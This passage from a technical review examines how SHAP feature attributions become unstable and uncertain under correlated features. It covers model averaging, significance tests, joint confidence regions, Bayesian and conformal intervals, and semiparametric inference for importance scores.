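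By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Part of this difference comes from the survey's design, because one unstable pair makes a dataset count as unstable, and a dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. Neither feature in the pair has to be important, so a dataset can count as unstable even if its most important features always keep the same order.

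The paper gives the survey's statistical power as 32% in one place and 60% in another. Both figures can be right if they assume different rates at which models contradict the usual order. The chance that at least three of 20 models contradict it is 32% if the true rate is 10%, and 60% if the true rate is 15%.

The paper concludes that the low power makes 68% a conservative estimate and that the true figure is probably 75–85%. This doesn't follow, because the survey can also produce false alarms. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of three or more contradictions. If a dataset had 30 such independent pairs, the chance that at least one would look unstable would be about 90%. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but it doesn't establish a lower bound on how common they are.

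### Averaging over retrained models

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) averages SHAP values over independently trained models. It first trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10–50% of the features, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group. DASH then discards models that predict much worse than the best one, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. A simpler alternative, seed averaging, averages SHAP values over 30 models trained with the same settings but different random seeds.

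Caraker and colleagues repeated each method 50 times and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting rankings. A value of 1 means every run produced the same ranking.

| Data | Best single model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer, 30 features | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
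| Superconductors, 81 features | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing, 8 features | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging, which seed averaging provides with very little extra programming. DASH does better than seed averaging on the breast cancer and superconductor data, but its selection of diverse models adds little stability. Choosing models at random from the same pool gave 0.919 on the breast cancer data, against 0.925 for DASH. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models gave 0.976, better than DASH.

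When two features have similar importance, attributions must be averaged over many models. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the minimum number as 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average difference between the two attributions and σ is its standard deviation across models. For worst perimeter and worst area, this comes to about 120 models. With averages over 25 models, the flip rate was still 30%. The paper reports a flip rate of zero with 50 models, but the test had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 probably used the same ones.

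Averaging also leaves most of the uncertainty from finite data. Caraker and colleagues simulated seven datasets and trained models on each with seven seeds. Compared with the best single model, DASH reduced the variation due to the seeds by 86% but the variation due to the dataset by only 31%. In the tests on real data, every run used the same data split, so the stability scores do not include this uncertainty.

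A stable ranking can still credit the wrong feature. In another simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. Every method ranked the features the same way in all 50 runs, but x₂ received 6.8% of the credit from the best single model, 7.4% from seed averaging and 8.9% from DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, it received 17.3% from DASH. Some of the averaged models rely partly on x₂, so the average includes the credit they give it.

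### What a significant difference shows

The authors recommend a test for deciding whether the order of two features is reliable. Train M models, compute the difference between the two attributions in each, and calculate

Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

If Z is at least 1.96, they regard the order as stable and put the flip rate at about 2.5% or less.

This conclusion contradicts the paper's formula. If the differences are roughly normal, a single model reverses the average order with probability Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With Z = 1.96 and M = 25 models, that probability is Φ(−0.39), or 35%. Two models would give different orders 45% of the time.

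| Models trained | Chance that a single model contradicts the average order when Z = 1.96 | Z needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 3.7 |
| 25 | 35% | 8.2 |
| 100 | 42% | 16.4 |

The 2.5% is about how often an average over another 25 models would reverse the order if the true difference equals the estimated one. The test therefore suits an analyst who wants to report the average order. It can't show that one model's ranking would survive retraining. Training more models makes it easier to mistake a significant result for evidence that the ranking would survive, because even a tiny average difference eventually becomes significant.

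The formula holds up fairly well on the paper's 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, grouped by the ratio of the mean difference to its standard deviation. For ratios between 0.5 and 1, it predicted that single models would contradict the average order 22.7% of the time, and the observed rate was 22.9%. For ratios below 0.5, which include the case of Z = 1.96 with 25 models, it predicted 40%, and the observed rate was 18%. The 35% may therefore be too high for a typical pair, but even 18% is far above 2.5%.

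They also found a correlation of −0.89 between Z and the flip rate in the breast cancer data. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both numbers are calculated from the same attributions. Random numbers gave a correlation of −0.56. An analyst who wants the flip rate can count how many of the retrained models reverse the order.

### Does the average describe the deployed model?

Attributions averaged over retrained models describe a model that may not exist. Shapley values are additive, so if every model uses the same value function and background data, the average of their SHAP values equals the SHAP values of the average model. For the models 2x₁ and 2x₂, the average attributions of 2 and 2 are exactly right for the average model, x₁ + x₂. A bank that deploys x₁ + x₂ can report them unchanged, but if it deploys 2x₁, they are wrong for every decision it makes.

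This exact match requires averaging the signed values. *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute values, and the result may not describe either the individual models or their average. Suppose one model is 100x₁ − 98x₂ and another is −98x₁ + 100x₂. For a person whose features are both 2 above their means, each feature's signed attributions average 2, while its absolute attributions average 198.

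Caraker and colleagues present DASH as an offline check on a deployed model, and sensibly recommend recording that model's own SHAP rankings next to the average. *The Attribution Impossibility* makes the stronger claim that a SHAP audit for discrimination amounts to a coin flip when a protected feature has a correlated substitute, because retraining can change which of the two ranks higher. This is true of an audit of the training procedure, but two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same definition and enough computing power will get the same answer. In the earlier court example, where the model uses a convict's record and ignores race, an average over retrained models could give race some of the credit and wrongly suggest that the deployed model discriminates. If the deployed model did use race, the average could understate how much.

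A lender that has to answer questions from both refused applicants and its own researchers can draw the deployed model's attribution as a bar and each retrained model's attribution as a dot beside it. The caption can explain that the dots come from models that weren't used in the decision.

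## Joint uncertainty and confidence sets for the true relationship

Retraining shows how much equally accurate models disagree, but the range of their attributions has no guaranteed probability of containing the true values. A scientist needs a range with that guarantee and, when features are correlated, also needs to know which errors tend to occur together. Linear regression is the easiest case to start with because its uncertainty has an exact formula.

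### Two nearly collinear coefficients

Suppose the outcome is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise with variance 1. An analyst has 100 rows in which both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. We can rewrite the model as

(β₁ + β₂) × ½(x₁ + x₂) + (β₁ − β₂) × ½(x₁ − x₂)

This is a regression on two new features, the average of x₁ and x₂ and half their difference. The new features are uncorrelated, so each coefficient has the same variance as in a regression on that feature alone, which is the noise variance divided by the number of rows times the feature's variance. The average has a variance of ½(1 + 0.99) = 0.995, and half the difference has a variance of ½(1 − 0.99) = 0.005. Writing β̂ for an estimate, we get

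Var(β̂₁ + β̂₂) = 1 / (100 × 0.995) = 0.01005

Var(β̂₁ − β̂₂) = 1 / (100 × 0.005) = 2

Each original coefficient is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so

Var(β̂₁) = Var(β̂₂) = ¼(0.01005 + 2) = 0.5025

Cov(β̂₁, β̂₂) = ¼(0.01005 − 2) = −0.4975

The correlation between the two estimates is −0.4975 / 0.5025 = −0.99. If one coefficient is too high, the other is almost certainly too low by nearly the same amount.

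| Quantity | Standard error | Standard error if the estimates were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Either coefficient | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Their sum | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Their difference | 1.41 | 1.00 |

A reader who sees only the two standard errors of 0.71 and assumes the estimates are independent will overstate the uncertainty in the sum tenfold and be too confident about the difference, which determines the ranking. Estimating the difference as precisely as the sum would take about 20,000 rows.

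With more features, the same calculation uses matrices. If X is the table of features and σ² is the noise variance, the covariance matrix of the coefficients is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Hastie, 2020, *Ridge Regularization*).

### From coefficients to attributions

A marginal attribution in a linear model is the feature's coefficient times the person's deviation from that feature's mean. For someone who is 2 above the mean on both features, each attribution has a standard error of 1.42, and their total has one of 0.20. If both estimated coefficients are 1, the 95% interval is −0.78 to 4.78 for each attribution and 3.61 to 4.39 for the total.

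The trade-off depends on the person's feature values. Someone who is 0.1 above the mean on x₁ and 0.1 below it on x₂ has attributions of 0.1β₁ and −0.1β₂. The minus sign makes the correlation between the two attributions +0.99, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. The covariance matrix therefore has to be calculated from each person's own values.

Conditional attributions behave very differently. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the formula

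φ₁ = β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

For the person with a 2 on both features, the conditional attribution for x₁ is 1.01β₁ + 0.99β₂, which is almost exactly the well-determined sum β₁ + β₂. If we treat ρ as known, its standard error is 0.10, about a fourteenth of the marginal attribution's, and the correlation between the two features' conditional attributions is +0.96. The interval is short because the conditional attribution barely depends on how the effect is split between β₁ and β₂. As shown earlier, the conditional definition gives almost the same attributions for the models 2x₁ and 2x₂, so a scientist can't use the short interval to determine which model is right.

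### What separate intervals lose

A 95% confidence region for both coefficients together consists of all pairs that satisfy

(error in the sum / 0.10)² + (error in the difference / 1.41)² ≤ 5.99

where each error is the distance from the estimate. The region is a long, thin ellipse that reaches 0.25 to either side in the sum and 3.46 to either side in the difference.

Two separate 95% intervals form a rectangle instead. In this example, the rectangle contains both true coefficients in about 94% of studies, close to the intended 95%. But its area is nearly six times that of the ellipse, and most of the extra area consists of coefficient pairs that the data rule out. At one corner, both coefficients are 1.39 above their estimates, which would put their sum 28 standard errors above its estimate.

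Joint coverage falls as the number of features grows. If 30 independent intervals each have 95% coverage, the chance that all of them contain their true values is only 21%. Ewald and colleagues recommend controlling either the chance of at least one false finding or the expected share of findings that are false. The simplest such correction restores joint coverage by lengthening every interval, which makes the rectangle they form even larger.

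Separate intervals can also make it look as if no feature matters. If both estimated coefficients are 1, each interval runs from −0.39 to 2.39 and includes zero, although their sum is 2 ± 0.20. *Bayesian version of Does model averaging make sense?* (Vehtari, 2017) shows a similar case with 200 simulated counts and four features that add up to almost exactly 1. Only x₁ and x₂ affect the counts. The 95% posterior interval of every coefficient included zero, but the joint posterior for the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ excluded the point where both are zero. In cross-validation, the model with all four features predicted far better than a model with no features.

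| | Intercept | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −5.8 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior mean | 2.5 | −2.0 | 6.5 | −8.9 | −8.7 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Every coefficient is 8 or 9 too low, and the intercept is about 8 too high. Because the features add up to almost 1, these errors nearly cancel in the predictions. The estimated difference between the coefficients of x₂ and x₁ is 8.5, close to the true 8.9. The coefficient errors all have the same sign here, but they had opposite signs in the two-feature example. A reader can't tell from a chart of separate error bars whether the errors share a sign.

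Vehtari then selected a smaller model with only x₁ and x₂. Its 90% intervals, 5.9 to 7.7 and 14.1 to 16.2, each contain the true value. Dropping x₃ and x₄ works because they have no effect. If two features were near-copies of each other, dropping either one would produce an equally short interval for the other, and at least one of those intervals would be wrong.

### Three ways to cover the best model's attribution

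Most prediction models have no formula like the one for linear regression. Marx and colleagues propose three general methods for building an interval around the attribution of the best model in the chosen class, the one with the lowest expected loss in the population. If the class contains the true relationship, that relationship is the best model.

The frequentist method finds the lowest and highest attribution among all models that fit nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Learning theory gives a number ε such that, with 95% probability, every model's training loss is within ε of its population loss. Training loss can then overstate the best possible model's population loss by at most ε and understate the best-fitting model's by at most ε, so the two models' training losses differ by at most 2ε. The analyst therefore searches all models whose training loss is within 2ε of the lowest.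 These models form a Rashomon set, but its tolerance comes from theory and shrinks as rows are added.

To carry out the search, the analyst trains models to minimise

λ × attribution + (1 − λ) × training loss

for a series of values of λ between 0 and 1, and then repeats this with the sign of the attribution reversed. The most extreme attributions among the models that stay within the limit become the ends of the interval. The interval has at least 95% coverage whichever model in the class is the true one, provided the search finds the real extremes. A search that stops short makes the interval too narrow.

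The Bayesian method draws models from the posterior, computes attributions for each one, and cuts off the most extreme values at both ends. With 100 draws, the 95% interval runs from the second-lowest attribution to the second-highest. Another draw would be equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, so it would have a 97/101 (96%) chance of landing inside the interval. The guarantee holds for the dataset at hand, but only if the prior is right and the draws come from the exact posterior. For neural networks, exact draws usually require too much computation.

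The third method borrows from conformal prediction, a technique that sets the width of an interval by looking at how large past errors were. Nobody has past cases in which the true attribution is known, so Marx and colleagues simulate them:

1. Draw a model from the prior.
2. Keep the real features, but generate new outcomes from the drawn model.
3. Train a model on these outcomes in the usual way.
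4. Record the distance between the trained model's attribution and the drawn model's.

After 100 repetitions, the 96th-smallest distance is the half-width of a 95% interval around the attribution of the model trained on the real data. This method needs no posterior, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over models drawn from the prior, not for the particular dataset. The interval's width depends on the features and the prior but not on the observed outcomes, so surprising outcomes don't widen it.

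All three methods can cover several attributions at once, but the shape of the conformal region depends on how distance is defined. Ordinary distance gives a disc. In the two-feature example, with a standard normal prior for each coefficient and estimates equal to the posterior mean, the disc would have a radius of about 1.4 and more than six times the area of the matching ellipse. A distance that weights errors in the sum more heavily than errors in the difference would recover the ellipse.

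### The test at a correlation of 0.99

Marx and colleagues tested the methods on three normally distributed features. The first two had a correlation of 0.99, and the third was independent of both. They drew 100 true linear models with standard normal coefficients, generated 100 rows from each with noise variance 1, and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true attribution. For comparison, they refitted a model many times and used the spread of its attributions.

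| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting on subsamples | 51% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |

Each percentage comes from 300 intervals, so sampling error alone could move it by two or three points. The figures also combine the correlated pair with the third feature, which is easier to cover. If the refitting intervals covered the third feature 95% of the time, they covered the correlated pair less than 30% of the time.

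The frequentist intervals are about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones because they are based on a worst-case bound. One term in the formula for ε is 3√(ln(1/α)/2n), which is 0.37 for n = 100 rows and an error rate α of 5%. The tolerance of 2ε is therefore at least 0.73. In the two-feature regression, an exact 95% interval for one coefficient corresponds to a tolerance of 1.96²/100 = 0.038. Widths grow with the square root of the tolerance, so this term alone would make the interval more than four times as wide as the exact one.

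Marx and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method when exact posterior draws are available and the conformal method when they aren't. They reserve the frequentist method for analysts who have no prior.

### Why refitted models agree on the wrong split

The refitted models in this test used ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the search above.) Hastie's formulas show that the penalty multiplies the estimate along each direction in the data by d²/(d² + λ), where d² measures how much the data vary in that direction. In the two-feature example, d² is 199 for the sum and 1 for the difference, so a penalty of λ = 1 leaves the sum almost unchanged and halves the difference.

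The table shows the effect when the true model is 2x₁. The standard errors describe the variation across real studies with 100 new rows each.

| λ | Average coefficient of x₁ | Average coefficient of x₂ | Standard error of each | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.017 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.035 |

With λ = 10, models from different studies have similar coefficients. In 95% of them, the coefficient of x₁ lies between 0.89 and 1.20, far from the true value of 2. This similarity comes more from the penalty than from the data, because the penalty pulls every model towards an even split between the correlated features. Prediction error hardly reveals the bias, and with λ = 1 it is even slightly lower than without a penalty.

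Subsampling can reduce the spread further. If each subsample contains a share q of the rows, the variance between unpenalised refits is roughly (1/q − 1) times the variance between real studies. With 80% of the rows, the variance is about a quarter of what it should be, so the error bars are about half as long as they should be. Marx and colleagues do not report their penalty or subsample size, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 51%.

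Their conformal intervals use the same kind of ridge fits, but they account for the bias that the spread between refits misses, because they are based on the distance from each fitted model to the known truth.

The same thing can happen with other models. Hastie notes that random forests spread their reliance across features when each split can choose from only some of them, and compares this to ridge regression. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training, has a similar effect. Agreement with refitted models is therefore a weak test of an interval. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) checks whether its longer intervals belong to attributions that vary more between bootstrap refits. If interval length and this variation were highly correlated, the intervals could replace refitting and take less computation, but they could still miss the true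 attribution as often as refitting does.

A prior can produce the same kind of agreement. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, *FADO*, on simulated datasets to estimate how much the outcome would change if someone intervened on each feature, which is not a Shapley value. When the data are compatible with several answers, the ideal network outputs their average, weighted by the prior used to generate the simulations. With enough rows, repeated studies would therefore give nearly the same estimate even if the true effect were far from it.

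### How much the prior matters

The Bayesian and conformal results above come from tests in which the prior was exactly right. Marx and colleagues also ran tests with the same prior but drew the true models from a different distribution.

| True coefficients | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the prior assumes | 95% | 0.97 | 96% | 1.05 |
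| Mean 1 instead of 0 | 75% | 0.86 | 99% | 1.06 |
| Variance ½ instead of 1 | 96% | 0.87 | 98% | 1.06 |

Collinearity doesn't explain the drop to 75%. Adding 1 to the mean of every coefficient leaves the difference between the first two unchanged on average, so the prior for the difference is still correct. The prior for the sum is wrong, but 100 rows of data outweigh it, leaving a bias of about a tenth of a standard error. An exact posterior should therefore have kept its coverage close to 95%. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

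A prior that is wrong about the difference between the coefficients can greatly reduce the credible interval's coverage. If the coefficients have independent standard normal priors, their difference has a prior variance of 2, the same as the sampling variance of its estimate in the two-feature example. The posterior mean is then half the estimate, and the 95% credible interval extends 1.96 to either side, with coverage that depends on the true difference.

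| True difference between the coefficients | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 48% |

Averaged over the prior, the coverage is exactly 95%. For a scientist whose true model happens to be 4x₁, it is 48%.

When two features are identical, even unlimited data determine only the sum of their coefficients, and the prior determines how that sum is split. If the sum is 2, for example, the interval for the first coefficient can be almost anything, depending on the prior.

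| Prior for each coefficient | 95% interval for the coefficient of x₁ |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | −0.39 to 2.39 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | −12.9 to 14.9 |
| Exponential, which rules out negative values | 0.05 to 1.95 |

A completely flat prior gives no interval. *Problematic Posteriors*, part of the guide to the Bayesian statistics program Stan, describes the result as a ridge in the posterior. The ridge extends without limit, so its total probability is infinite.

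This is a reason to choose the prior carefully, not to avoid having one. *Collinearity in Bayesian models* (2019) recommends informative priors for nearly collinear features because the data provide so little information about the separate coefficients. If a biologist knows that neither of two genes can lower the risk, the exponential prior is a reasonable way to use that knowledge. An analyst without such knowledge can report the interval under several priors. If the interval changes as much as it does in the table, only the sum is worth reporting.

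The influence of the prior is harder to see in a neural network. Marx and colleagues applied the conformal method to eight real datasets, using networks with random normal weights as the prior. In the dataset on cars' fuel economy, engine displacement, horsepower and weight all had high importance and little uncertainty. This is surprising, because heavy cars tend to have large, powerful engines, which should make it hard to divide the credit among the three features. The prior may be partly responsible. In a wide network with random weights, every input has roughly the same influence, so the calibration contains hardly any cases in which one feature has all the influence and its near-copy has none.

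### Other Bayesian and conformal intervals

Several other methods use the same techniques to estimate different quantities. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) uses conformal prediction to find a range that will probably contain a new person's attribution under a fixed model. In a simulation, the coverage was very close to the 90% target. Such a range mainly describes how much people differ, so it stays wide however many rows the analyst collects.

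*LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the model fixed. A feature's score for each person is the average squared change in the prediction when the feature is replaced with values that are plausible given the other features. The credible interval reflects uncertainty about which values are plausible. For the model 2x₁ at a correlation of 0.99, x₁ varies little once x₂ is known, so its score averages only 0.16 across people, compared with 8 if the features were independent. As with a low total index, a short interval around 0.16 wouldn't mean that the model ignores x₁.

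RuleSHAP, the Bayesian method in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025), is closer to what a scientist needs because its intervals include uncertainty about the model. The paper compares it with two other Bayesian methods on simulated datasets of 500 to 3,000 rows with ten features. It counts how often the 95% credible intervals for individual Shapley values exclude zero, which should be rare for useless features and common for useful ones. But the correlation between features was only 0.3. In a linear regression with ten such features, that raises the variance of each coefficient by about 30%, whereas a correlation of 0.99 between two features multiplies it by 50. Good results at 0.3 are therefore little evidence of how well the method works when features are nearly collinear.

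Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) calculate the joint uncertainty directly in *Explaining the Uncertain*. They use Gaussian processes, a type of Bayesian model in which the predictions for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Shapley values are weighted sums of the value function, so the attributions are jointly normal too. If v lists the value function for every subset of features and the matrix A contains the Shapley weights, then

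mean of the attributions = A × mean of v

covariance of the attributions = A × covariance of v × Aᵀ

This gives every error bar and every correlation between errors without drawing and explaining many separate models. An extended version adds the sampling error of Kernel SHAP. Chau and colleagues also prove that dividing the prediction's variance among the features with the Shapley formula doesn't give the right error bars. For instance, in the two-feature example, the prediction for the person who is 2 above the mean on both features has a variance of 0.04, but each marginal attribution has a variance of 2.

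They illustrated the method on the breast cancer data but did not measure coverage. For one patient, worst fractal dimension and worst perimeter had similar attributions, but the first was much more uncertain. The uncertainty also affected the ranking of features in a global chart. Worst fractal dimension ranked above worst concave points when they averaged the absolute attributions over the posterior, but below it when they averaged each attribution over the posterior before taking absolute values.

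An average of absolute values needs care when features are nearly collinear, because uncertainty alone lengthens its bar. In the two-feature regression, a coefficient with an estimate of zero and a standard error of 0.71 has an average absolute value of 0.57. Collecting more data would shorten that bar even if the estimate stayed at zero.

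## Confidence intervals for importance and their failure near collinearity

The Bayesian intervals in the previous section depend on a prior, and the frequentist ones are several times wider than necessary. For global importance scores, another option is semiparametric inference. It gives a confidence interval for one number, such as the share of an outcome's variance that a feature explains, without assuming the shape of the relationship between the features and the outcome. A flexible algorithm estimates that relationship, and the theory describes how errors in the estimate affect the number.

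### Influence functions, bias correction and sample splitting

In the simplest case, the estimate is an average, and each row shifts it in proportion to the difference between the row's value and the average. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. Many complicated estimates also behave like averages when n is large. An influence function measures each row's effect on such an estimate, and the standard error comes from the same formula, with the function's values in place of the differences.

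This formula is not enough when the estimate depends on a learned function. Suppose an outcome Y has mean 0, and we want to estimate the variance of its best prediction from the features, μ(X), which is 4. If the learned function μ̂ shrinks every prediction by 10%, as penalised methods often do, the average of μ̂(X)² is only 0.9² × 4 = 3.24. The standard error doesn't reflect this bias because it only measures variation between rows.

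The influence function also provides a correction. For this quantity, it contains the term 2μ(X)(Y − μ(X)), which averages zero if μ is correct. Computing this term with the learned function and adding it contributes 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.72, which brings the estimate to 3.96. The estimate is now only 1% off, even though the learned function is still 10% off, because the estimate's error depends on the square of the function's error.

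The correction matters because sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, while the error of flexible algorithms usually shrinks more slowly. With 10,000 rows, 1/√n is 0.01, so the error in the learned function would have to be well below 0.01 to be negligible without the correction, but only well below 0.1 with it. In general, the correction requires this error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which many algorithms can achieve if the relationship is smooth enough.

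The correction uses the residuals Y − μ̂(X), which are too small on the training rows because the algorithm has partly fitted their noise. The analyst therefore trains on some rows and computes the correction on others. Cross-fitting does this while still using every row for both steps. It splits the rows into, say, five parts, trains on four, computes the correction on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once.

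### Importance for the best possible predictor

*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) applies these ideas to Shapley values. It defines the value of a feature set S as the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses only the features in S. This definition doesn't involve a fitted model, so a scientist can use the interval to draw conclusions about the population.

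If R² measures accuracy, the best predictor is the conditional mean of Y given the features in S, and the scores are Shapley effects for the outcome. This framework belongs with the conditional definition, although Gnasso describes it as closely tied to the marginal one. In Williamson and Feng's simulation, a feature with no effect on the outcome has a true importance of 0.04 because it has a correlation of 0.7 with a feature that does affect the outcome.

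Their estimator needs no separate correction term. In the example above, the corrected contribution of each row is μ̂² + 2μ̂(Y − μ̂), which equals Y² − (Y − μ̂)². This is the amount by which the learned function reduces the squared error for that row, so measuring accuracy on held-out rows already includes the correction. The same reasoning applies to other measures of accuracy, because accuracy is nearly flat around its maximum at the best predictor, and small errors in the predictor therefore reduce it very little.

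With 37 features there are 137 billion subsets, each with its own best predictor. Williamson and Feng therefore sample subsets with the Kernel SHAP weights, train a model for each one and combine the accuracies in a weighted regression. With n rows and γn sampled subsets, the variance of a score is approximately

(1/n) × [ variance from sampling rows + (1/γ) × variance from sampling subsets ]

Sampling more subsets shrinks only the second term, so sampling many times more subsets than rows has little benefit. Most draws repeat very small or very large subsets, which keeps the number of models manageable.

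They tested the intervals on simulated data with 200 features, most of them noise, using 1,000 datasets of each size. Coverage rose towards 95% as the number of rows grew from 500 to 4,000, but no correlation between features exceeded 0.7. On the records of 4,000 intensive-care patients, they needed models for only 119 subsets of features. Boosted trees and neural networks ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for average absolute SHAP values. One would hope for such agreement when both algorithms estimate the same population quantity. The intervals were quite wide, and they apply only to global scores. For a single patient's attribution, they write that valid inference "appears difficult, if not impossible".

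### The mean absolute SHAP value

The most common global SHAP chart instead shows the average absolute SHAP value of each feature, usually under the marginal definition. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for this average and for the average squared SHAP value. Both averages are for SHAP values of the true regression function μ, not of a fitted model.

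Two learned functions can now be wrong. The SHAP values φ̂ are estimates, and they depend on μ̂, which is also an estimate. The method therefore needs two corrections. It takes two rows, with features X and X′, and computes

|φ̂(X)|ᵖ + γ̂(X) × [ ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X) ] + α̂(X′) × [ Y′ − μ̂(X′) ]

where p is 1 for the absolute value and 2 for the square. The first row is the person to explain, and the second supplies values for the unknown features. ψ is the SHAP value computed from μ̂ with only that second row as background. The middle term corrects errors in φ̂, and the last term uses a real outcome to correct errors in μ̂. The estimate is the average over all pairs of rows.

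For the square, γ is simply 2φ, the slope of φ². The absolute value has no slope at zero, where it jumps from −1 to 1, and many people may have a SHAP value of exactly zero because the feature is irrelevant to them. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |φ| with the smooth function

|φ| × tanh(β|φ|)

With β = 10, a SHAP value of 0.5 is practically unchanged, 0.05 becomes 0.023, and zero stays zero. To target the true absolute value, β has to grow with the number of rows. But a larger β makes the curve bend more sharply near zero, which magnifies errors in φ̂. If the SHAP values have a bounded density near zero, β must grow faster than n^(1/4), and the error in φ̂ must shrink faster than n^(−3/8). For the average square, it is enough for the error to shrink at the rate n^(−1/4), so a confidence interval is easier to construct for that summary, although it is less popular.

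Correlated features cause a further difficulty in the last term. The function α contains density ratios, which measure how much more common a combination of values would be if the features were independent. For example, if two normal features have a correlation of 0.9, a person two standard deviations above the mean on one and two below on the other would be about two quadrillion times as common under independence. The theory requires slightly more than a finite variance for these ratios, which Whitehouse and colleagues call a mild assumption. For two normal features, this assumption fails once the correlation reaches 0.5. The intervals might still work beyond that point, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

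The paper's experiments test how accurately a corrected method learns SHAP values, but no simulation measures the coverage of confidence intervals. With 20,000 rows, the corrected method's mean squared error was 0.14, compared with 0.29 for an uncorrected method. Part of that gain may come from using more data in each learning step, because the corrected method used every row for both steps and the uncorrected one used half the rows for each.

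### Gnasso's estimator for conditional importance

Gnasso estimates the conditional importance of features in a given model f. The target is the Shapley effect before division by the output's variance, so it equals 2.72 for x₁ in the earlier worked example. The estimator works as follows:

1. Split the rows into three parts. For each part, fit a Gaussian copula to the other two to describe how the features depend on each other.
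2. Draw 30 random orders of the features. In each order, let S be the set of features that come before feature j.
3. For each row in the part, draw 20 sets of values for the unknown features given the features in S, run the model on them and average the outputs. This average is the best guess of the model's output from S. Then do the same with feature j added to S.
4. Compute how much adding feature j reduces the squared error of the guess, and average this over the orders.
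5. Average the results over all rows.

As a formula, with M orders and n rows,

Ψ̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/M) Σₘ [ δ̂(Xᵢ, Sₘ) − δ̂(Xᵢ, Sₘ ∪ {j}) ]

where δ̂ is the estimated squared error of the guess. The standard error is the standard deviation of the row results divided by √n, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

Squaring the error in step 4 would introduce a bias, because an average of 20 draws only approximates the true mean. If the draws have variance V, the squared error would be too high by V/20 on average. Knowing feature j lowers V, so the bias wouldn't cancel in the subtraction, and every importance score would be 5% too high on average. For a true score of 4, the bias would be 0.2, about 70% of the standard error with 500 rows.

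The remedy is to split the draws into two batches of ten. Let a and b be the averages of the two batches. The estimator replaces the square with the product

δ̂ = (f − a) × (f − b)

The random errors in a and b are independent and average zero, so the product is correct on average. Small errors in the copula need no separate correction. The true conditional mean minimizes squared error, so a small mistake in it has an effect proportional only to the square of the mistake, as with Williamson and Feng.

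### Coverage falls as correlation rises

The intervals work well when features are independent. Gnasso simulated 100 datasets of 500 rows with five independent normal features and the model 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Coverage was between 91% and 96% for all five features. In a separate test with 80 datasets per setting, a feature with a coefficient of 0.25 was significant in 99% of datasets, and a feature with a coefficient of zero was significant in 5%.

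The next simulation introduced a correlation between x₁ and x₂ and used 60 datasets for each setting.

| Correlation | Coverage, x₁ | Coverage, x₂ | Average interval width, x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% | 1.17 |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% | 1.15 |

With 60 datasets, the coverage figures can easily be off by three to six points, but coverage falls by far more than that at 0.9. The interval for x₁ hardly changes width, so a reader couldn't tell from the chart that coverage had fallen.

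More data makes coverage worse. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage for x₁ fell from 76% with 500 rows to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The intervals became shorter, but the estimates varied between datasets almost as much as before.

Gnasso attributes this to the copula. Near-collinearity magnifies small errors in the fitted dependence, so the squared error that the theory treats as negligible may be too large to ignore.

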